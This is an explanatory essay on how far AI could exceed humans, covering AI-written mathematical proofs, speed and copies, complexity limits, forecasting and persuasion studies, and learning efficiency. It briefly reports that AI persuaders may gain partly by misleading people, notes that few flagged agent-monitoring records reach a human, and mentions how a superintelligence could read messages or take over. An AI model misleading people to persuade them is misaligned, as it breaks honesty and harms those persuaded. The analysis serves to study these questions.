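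Even a proof that passes Lean's checks can mislead. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the problem people wanted to solve. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The code may also contain a different argument from the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so mathematicians could know that the result was true while studying a different proof from the one Lean checked.

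The best-checked result in the collection concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. One of OpenAI's manuscripts contains a proof that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended claim.

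People can use such a result without knowing why it is true. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 result and uses it to improve an estimate of another number connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Its author did not examine the proof or the Lean code.

### What have they understood?

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for much of her career towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The collection included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. She told him that the proof relied on a bizarre new construction, "some alien craziness", and that she couldn't read it without AI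 help.

Her other comments make the proof seem less alien. She complained about irrelevant citations and missing explanations, which are faults in the writing. When she asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, what one part of the construction was for, it pieced together a reasonable answer from statements scattered across the paper. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and thought people had a lot to learn from "the aliens".

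Other mathematicians recognised human ideas in the model's solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned by how creatively the model had used it, but he could see what it had done.

Experts have made progress where they have put in the time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked the zeta proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* reports that three days later the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed the manuscript with a weaker bound of 11/12 was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Part of the argument builds on techniques he developed with Maksym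 Radziwiłł. In *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician supplied the idea for a variant, an AI model wrote the first proof, and the mathematician then improved it.

Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had a similar experience with a different conjecture. He and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof by GPT-6 Astra (Bañuelos, 2026, *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*). OpenAI published its own proof of the same conjecture four hours before they posted their version, but Kogler considers theirs much better.

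These cases favour Deutsch, but they are not a fair sample. Mathematicians start with the proofs that look important and readable, and people had edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it clearer. Other results are taking longer to understand. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had made his own work easier, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays from the Financial Times.

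An even harder case had appeared by then. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps that he couldn't yet fully explain. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports his warning that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

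No person can hold 17 million lines in mind, but the proof's length may be a poor guide to how difficult its ideas are. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted he had made the proof long partly as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, and others are still checking it. If his proof holds up, the theorem never required an argument beyond human reach. The extension model will have its first serious candidate for an idea that only machines understand if his proof fails and years of work on Alpöge's code produce nothing that a person can follow.

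## How much would a human-like mind gain from speed, memory and copies?

If the bounded-step model is right, no such idea will ever turn up, but a machine with more speed, more memory and many copies of itself might still be very powerful.

Aaronson's human at ten thousand times our speed would do 27 years of thinking each day and could fit a 40-year working life between Monday morning and Tuesday evening. In a single year, this mind would do ten thousand years of thinking, about twice as long as people have had writing. But if someone took two seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like five and a half hours, and waiting overnight for a dish of bacteria to grow would feel like nearly 14 years.

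Existing AI systems are much slower than that. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that they work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, since they can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. At 100 times human speed, a system would do a little over three months of human thinking in a day.

Extra memory helps with jobs that are slow mainly because people can't keep all the details in mind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software and cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads. That is one employee's guess about their own company's product, but nothing in the job was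 beyond human understanding.

### Which problems does speed help with?

The theory of computation in the earlier sections was about whether a machine can solve a problem at all. Complexity theory is about how much time or memory a solution takes, and especially how quickly they grow as the problem gets bigger.

Searching an unsorted list for a name is a linear problem, since a list twice as long takes twice as long to search. With ten thousand times the computation, a mind can search a list ten thousand times longer in the same time. Comparing every name with every other name is a quadratic problem. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work, so with the same increase in computation, the mind can only handle a list about a hundred times longer.

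Speed helps far less with a blind search, like the one through theories that Pinker described. If a plan consists of yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, each added choice doubles the work. Ten thousand lies between 2^13 and 2^14, so a mind ten thousand times faster can handle only 13 more choices in the same time, such as 53 instead of 40.

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the computation they require grows with their size. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, such as the square. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding a solution seems to take much longer. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved that quickly, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

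The travelling salesman problem, which is famously hard, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion trips. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need nearly two years to try them all. In the same time, a computer ten thousand times faster could try every trip through 23 cities.

### Does complexity rule out a rapid ascent?

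In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam argues that arithmetic of this kind makes a very rapid rise to superintelligence almost impossible. His main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still can't calculate the exact behaviour of molecules with more than a few electrons. They use approximations, and even for the fastest and least accurate of these, the computation needed grows with the square of the molecule's size.

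Naam then supposes that designing a mind is a quadratic problem too, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. In the same time, this AI could design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4. The successor could design an AI only 19 percent more intelligent than itself. The gains would keep shrinking, and together they would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

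The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam keeps the AI's resources fixed. If each generation in Naam's example had ten times as much computing power, the ceiling would be ten times higher. Each AI in the example also designs its successor from scratch, although it could start from a copy of itself. In an earlier version of the post, Naam concluded that the new AI would be only 70 percent as intelligent as its designer, and Gwern pointed out that the designer could do better by copying itself.

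Gwern replies more broadly that complexity theory usually describes the worst case, and often the computation needed to find an exact answer, while people mostly need a good answer to an ordinary case. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. They have also found the exact shortest route for a set of 85,900 cities. If a computer could solve the problem for twenty cities by trying every route, one ten thousand times faster could handle only about twenty-three in the same time, so nearly all of this progress came from better methods. People devised those methods, and a mind like ours with centuries of extra thinking time could presumably devise more.

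An intelligent agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that steers badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Encryption depends on problems that take too long to solve by brute force, but according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency gets around it by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys or exploiting faulty software. A superintelligence could read someone's messages in the same ways, without any new mathematics.

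Gwern adds that a small advantage at each step can decide the final result. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating nearly 500 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which gives it an expected score of 94 percent in a single game against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, in a project of a hundred steps, someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts, while someone who is right 99.9 percent of the time will do so in 90 percent.

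As a rough comparison, a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, so extra neurons apparently bring diminishing returns. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Returns have probably diminished a great deal at that scale, but humans still went to the Moon. So diminishing returns are no better a reason to rule out superintelligence than the high-IQ argument that Yudkowsky answered.

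Gwern is right that complexity theory puts only loose limits on what an AI could achieve. But shortcuts for planning delivery routes don't show that there are shortcuts for designing minds. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, calls it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, though its author admits that nobody can be sure. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

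Some problems probably have no shortcut. Amodei mentions chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements ten thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only 13 days.

### What if most of the work is waiting?

Even when speed helps a great deal with thinking, a project usually involves other work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a fraction f of the job has to run at its old speed and the remainder runs s times faster, then the whole job runs

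1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. This is known as Amdahl's law.

A ten-year research project might include one year of waiting for experiments. A mind that did everything else 100 times faster would finish in one year and 33 days. At 10,000 times faster, it would finish in one year and eight hours. The total speed-up approaches tenfold but never reaches it, because the experiments still take a year.

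The wait isn't fixed, though. If a researcher with more time to think designed better experiments and needed only half as many, the wait would fall to six months and the limit would rise to 20. Running experiments in parallel would also help, unless each one depended on the result of the last. Once thinking is very fast, shortening the wait helps much more than making thinking even faster.

AI companies already face this limit. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. According to The Decoder's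 *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, review already is the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

It is uncertain how much AI progress speeds up when people work faster. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. By Amdahl's formula, if a fivefold speedup only doubled the overall pace, three-eighths of the work would still be running at its old speed. Much of that could be waiting for computers, since *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that better AI software may depend on computing power, which is hard to increase quickly.

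The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. As Globaia reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. This rough estimate suggests that progress has sped up much less than code writing has.

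Waiting also matters if AI systems improve themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity in finite time unless each round of improvement takes almost no time.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from adding a little more of one input its "marginal returns". For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

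He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace.
- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human rules and habits.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people take time to change how they live.
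- **The laws of physics.** No signal can travel faster than light.

Intelligence can weaken some of these limits over time. A clever biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, and clever physicists might build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. Other delays would remain. Anthropic's examples, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, include learning what a drug does over decades of use and turning a stranger into an old friend.

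Amodei still expects high returns in biology, where he thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He notes that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

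This is reasonable evidence that biology has overlooked discoveries, but it doesn't show that finding them takes greater intelligence. Successful scientists get more money and better students, which could help explain why the same names recur. CRISPR may have been delayed because too few people were thinking about it. If so, a large number of ordinary biologists could have prevented the delay, and so could many copies of a human-like mind, without quality superintelligence.

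*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* is more pessimistic. It argues that a system can become good at solving problems only by encountering them, and that only slow, costly work in the real world supplies those problems. This claim is too strong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds. It is more convincing for running a hospital or winning a war.

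Some critics expect more from AI than Amodei does. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, complains that he seems to assume AIs will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, and that Amodei gives no reason why progress would stop there. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI. He answers that the other limits would reduce the effect on the world. That is a reason to expect slower consequences, but it doesn't explain why intelligence itself would level off.

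### What could many copies do?

Naam points out that the first AI smarter than a person would be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people, with all their computers, whose work went into building it. This is a strong objection to the idea that one such machine would immediately take over the world. The objection is much weaker if the machine's owners can make thousands more within days.

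Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful AI to be able to run millions of copies of it. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people who never slept. Laboratories have not reached that scale, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude does not yet choose problems to work on as well as a good researcher does, so 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers.

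Copies can learn together in ways that people can't. During training, many copies of a model can each work through different text, and the computers then combine the resulting changes into one set of numbers that every copy uses. Copies already at work can at least exchange notes. In another Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers.

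Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing. Two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had ten times as long. The experiment shows how cheap extra hours of work have become, but not that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. Humans also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

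More copies need more coordination. Ten workers form 45 pairs, but 30,000 form about 450 million, so a group that large can't all keep one another informed. Human organisations cope with managers and departments, which slow decisions and lose information. AI agents can read each other's reports much faster than people can, but somebody still has to decide which reports matter.

Supervision is hard to scale too. Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of these reach a human. A company that had people read every flagged record would lose much of the speed it had gained from the agents.

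Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if they are identical copies that always agree, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser. Giving copies different information or training would make them more useful as a group, but they would have less in common and need to explain more to one another.

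### Heat and the speed of light

Physics ultimately limits how fast minds can run and how many copies can run. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Today's AI chips use more than a hundred million times this much energy for one 16-bit arithmetic operation. Such an operation involves many bits, so the true gap is smaller but still very large.

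Current chipmaking methods will reach their limits much sooner, partly because moving data along wires takes energy too. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that these methods could yield chips about 200 times as energy-efficient as those made that year. Going further would require a different technology, perhaps one that avoids erasing most of its intermediate results.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a computer used the same energy per thought, Aaronson's fast human would need 200 kilowatts, and a 200-megawatt data centre could run a thousand of them. That amount of power is plausible, but nobody knows whether engineers can match the brain's efficiency.

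That much heat would destroy anything the size of a brain, so the machine would have to be larger, and its signals would have further to travel. A signal takes roughly a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain. For a mind ten thousand times as fast, the equivalent delay is a millionth of a second, and light travels 300 metres in that time. The machine could therefore fill a large building, and signals could still cross it as quickly, relative to its speed of thought, as they cross a brain. At a million times human speed, the machine would have to fit within three metres and get rid of 20 megawatts of heat. That would be difficult, although the core of a nuclear reactor gives off far more heat from a space not much larger.

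Distance would limit how closely fast copies could work together. A message through optical fibre from London to Sydney takes at least 85 milliseconds, which would feel like about 14 minutes to a mind ten thousand times as fast as ours. Copies on different continents would have to work more like separate people exchanging messages than like parts of one mind.

These limits are so distant that AI may reach others first. Anthropic thinks the pace of chip manufacturing or electricity grid growth could hold AI back, even if intelligence itself did not.

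## How far above the best humans can performance go?

Chips and electricity limit how much thinking a machine can do. How far it can outperform us also depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. In a few games, computer scientists have worked out perfect play, so we know the best possible result. In forecasting, chance limits how accurate anyone can be, though nobody knows where that limit is. For much of science and engineering, we have little idea whether the best human work is close to a limit.

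### Chess ratings and perfect play

In checkers, a perfect player could do only slightly better than the best human did. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best player of the 20th century, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years. A perfect player would have avoided those losses and might also have won some of the games he drew.

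Chess has far too many positions for a proof like this, so estimates of its headroom rely on ratings. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw counts as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and players who do worse lose them.

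Magnus Carlsen set the human record for a chess rating, 2882, in 2014. The CCRL, a group of hobbyists who play chess programs against one another, rates the best versions of the program Stockfish above 3600. Stockfish would easily beat Carlsen, but we can't measure the gap by subtracting one rating from the other, because programs almost never play rated games against people and the two sets of ratings have no common anchor.

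Estimates for perfect play are also near 3,600. One method, which the computer scientist Kenneth Regan helped develop, uses a strong chess program to grade the moves in many human games. Players with higher ratings make smaller errors on average, so we can extend the trend to the rating at which the average error would be zero. That rating is about 700 points above any human's, and the program grading the moves makes mistakes too. If Stockfish is already above 3,600, either the estimate is too low or the human and engine rating scales don't match.

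The results of computer tournaments are better evidence that programs are close to the ceiling. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw nearly all their games against one another, so organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and if they are right, two nearly perfect players would also draw nearly every game. A perfect player that chose at random among the moves that don't lose might even have a lower rating than Stockfish, because it would set no traps and might draw with grandmasters whom Stockfish beats.

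We can't use a 700-point gap in chess to predict the gap at other tasks, because its size depends on the rules of the game. If the better player always wins at some game, and the organisers start settling half the games by coin toss, the better player will score 75 percent. That corresponds to a lead of only 191 points, however large the difference in skill. Longer contests widen the gap. If there are no draws, two players who are 100 points apart would be about 190 points apart if each best-of-five match counted as one game. Doctors and physicists have no opponent to beat, so this kind of rating can't measure their performance.

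### How much of the future can anyone predict?

Forecasting is like the coin-toss game. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Someone who says 50 percent will score 0.25, someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22, and someone who knows the true chance will average 0.21. That 0.21 is irreducible error, which no amount of intelligence can remove without more information.

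In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to this limit in some important areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple software tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think AI can far outperform people at chess because speed matters so much there, but that few real-world tasks depend so much on speed.

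However, limits on prediction don't show that humans are near them, as Kaj Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He cites a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that experienced weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Shanteau attributed the difference mostly to feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. Parole officers may do badly partly because people are unpredictable, but also because nobody finds out what a prisoner who stayed in jail would have done outside. More intelligence wouldn't supply that information, though better use of old records might help.

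Skill also varies widely among human forecasters. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of what was possible, and there is no obvious reason to think the best had reached the limit.

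Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with experienced forecasters it calls Pros. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots trailed the Pros by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 93 percent of the time, so the summer result was effectively a tie. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

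The summer bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 did much worse, trailing by about 12 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if they are weaker. Pros also took the top four places on the individual leaderboard.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. On 5 September 2026 a bot won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot with less than 150 hours of work. But the humans who enter may not be the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test longer forecasts.

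### Have forecasters reached the ceiling?

The claim that AI has matched superforecasters comes from another test, ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions.

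Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in that 2024 sample had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions in teams. The company has an interest in the outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor also included teamwork as a condition in their prediction.

Good Judgment also noted that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including AI systems and human groups, had improved on those prices, and found that none clearly had after correcting for the number of tests. Market prices might be close to the best possible forecasts, or many forecasters might mostly repeat the price, in which case a tie between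 humans and machines would be weak evidence of how well either can forecast.

Some people do make money by using AI to bet against the market. FutureSearch, the company behind the bot in fifth place, had gained 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio, and a developer at a rival company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Spectacular wins are weak evidence that prices leave room for improvement, because thousands of people gamble on these markets and we hear about the luckiest. Steady gains by many AI forecasters over several years would be much stronger evidence.

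AI may also raise the ceiling by gathering more information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Better reasoning about the English-language news could not have supplied those figures. Irreducible error therefore depends on which facts a forecaster has.

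The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. AI caught up with the Pros within about a year, and nobody has shown it clearly ahead of the best human teams. If noise stopped it there, the scores should now level off, but the change between spring and summer was too small to tell a plateau from slow progress. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these, so current systems still have room to improve on them.

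### Can AI out-persuade the best humans?

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

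The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI also beat members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the average for AI.

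Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to similar limits on length and speed, at which point it exactly tied with the coached debaters. Before that, it wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from fitting more factual claims into each conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, so some of the possible gain over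 humans may come from misleading people.

This kind of superhuman persuasion fits the bounded-step model, because the AI's advantage came from its speed. When it had to write at the debaters' pace, its arguments were no more effective than theirs. A human team with a large stock of prepared replies might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

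In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly and the test therefore didn't show that AI could make them do something dangerous. By the same standard, these results don't show people acting against their own interests either, since they only gave away £1 or changed a survey answer, which required no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrow prediction therefore remains largely untested. But their underlying belief that trained humans are close to the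 limit of persuasion looks wrong for typed conversations between strangers, where AI had about one and a half times the effect of the elite debaters.

AI may have much less room to outperform the best humans at lasting persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That is too strong for forecasting, and for persuasion it holds only if one ignores the prediction's qualifier "against their own self-interest".

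### Tasks with no known ceiling

For many tasks, nobody has worked out either a perfect result or the amount of noise. Even in simple arithmetic, the room for improvement can be unknown. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and mathematicians have since brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer alone contains n^2 numbers, but nobody knows how close to 2 it can get.

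For tables with a thousand rows, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while n^2 is only a million. The methods with the lowest exponents are too cumbersome for practical use, so an actual computer would gain much less than a thousandfold. Still, people used the school method for about a century without any sign that a better one existed, and they couldn't judge how far it was from the limit just because it was the best so far.

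In drug design and scientific theory, we rarely have even a bound like n^2 to limit our guesses about how much performance can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people are close to the limit at most real-world tasks, but we can't infer this from the fact that nobody has done better. We also can't infer that a superintelligence would find vast improvements.

### Is there a best possible learner?

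A mind that learned much faster than we do would have an advantage at all these tasks. Sotala therefore asks how much better than humans AI could become at learning from little data which actions further its goals. François Chollet thinks this ability also has a ceiling.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since further improvements are marginal once the ball is nearly round.

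How much this limits AI depends on how close humans already are to the best possible learner. If the best possible learner needs 100 examples to learn a skill and a person needs 150, a machine can be at most 1.5 times as efficient as the person. If the person needs 10,000, a machine could be up to 100 times as efficient. Towell takes Chollet to mean that humans are already close to the optimum, which Towell identifies as Solomonoff induction, but Chollet makes neither claim in the words Towell quotes.

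Solomonoff induction, the idealised method Yudkowsky used in his reply to Chollet, is still the best-known candidate. Before seeing any data, it gives each possible program a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards every program that conflicts with the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

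A simple version with yes-or-no data shows why this works so well. Suppose a program 100 bits long produces the data. Mathematicians can set up the programming language so that all the weights add up to at most 1. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong answer, and they all drop out. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−m). The correct program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−100), so the method can make at most 100 mistakes, even if it goes on predicting for ever.

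Nobody has measured how far humans are from this optimum, because no computer can run the full method, which requires working out which programs ever stop (Turing's halting problem). The optimum also depends on the programming language, since a pattern that takes 100 bits to describe in one language might take 300 in another. This difference hardly matters over millions of predictions, but it matters a great deal to someone learning from ten examples. People also start with what they have gained from evolution and earlier learning.

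Psychologists can compare people's judgments with the best possible ones on small problems where the right starting assumptions are known. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how much money a film would make in total, given what it had made so far. For most of the questions, the median answer was close to the best possible one. But medians hide individual mistakes, and the questions were about familiar things, so the results are a poor guide to how efficiently anyone would learn a new science.

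Towell argues that human learning is efficient only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. He points to AlphaFold, which predicts how hundreds or thousands of parts of a protein interact, far more than a person can keep in mind. AlphaFold shows that a system with more capacity can outdo us, but it learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, so it isn't evidence of unusually efficient learning. Even if Chollet is right that humans convert experience into skill almost as efficiently as possible, machines could still go far beyond us by having more experience to convert.

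### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring how AI learns. It puts the player in a small, unfamiliar video game without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. At release, the best score the foundation recorded for a leading AI model was about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and scores have risen further since.

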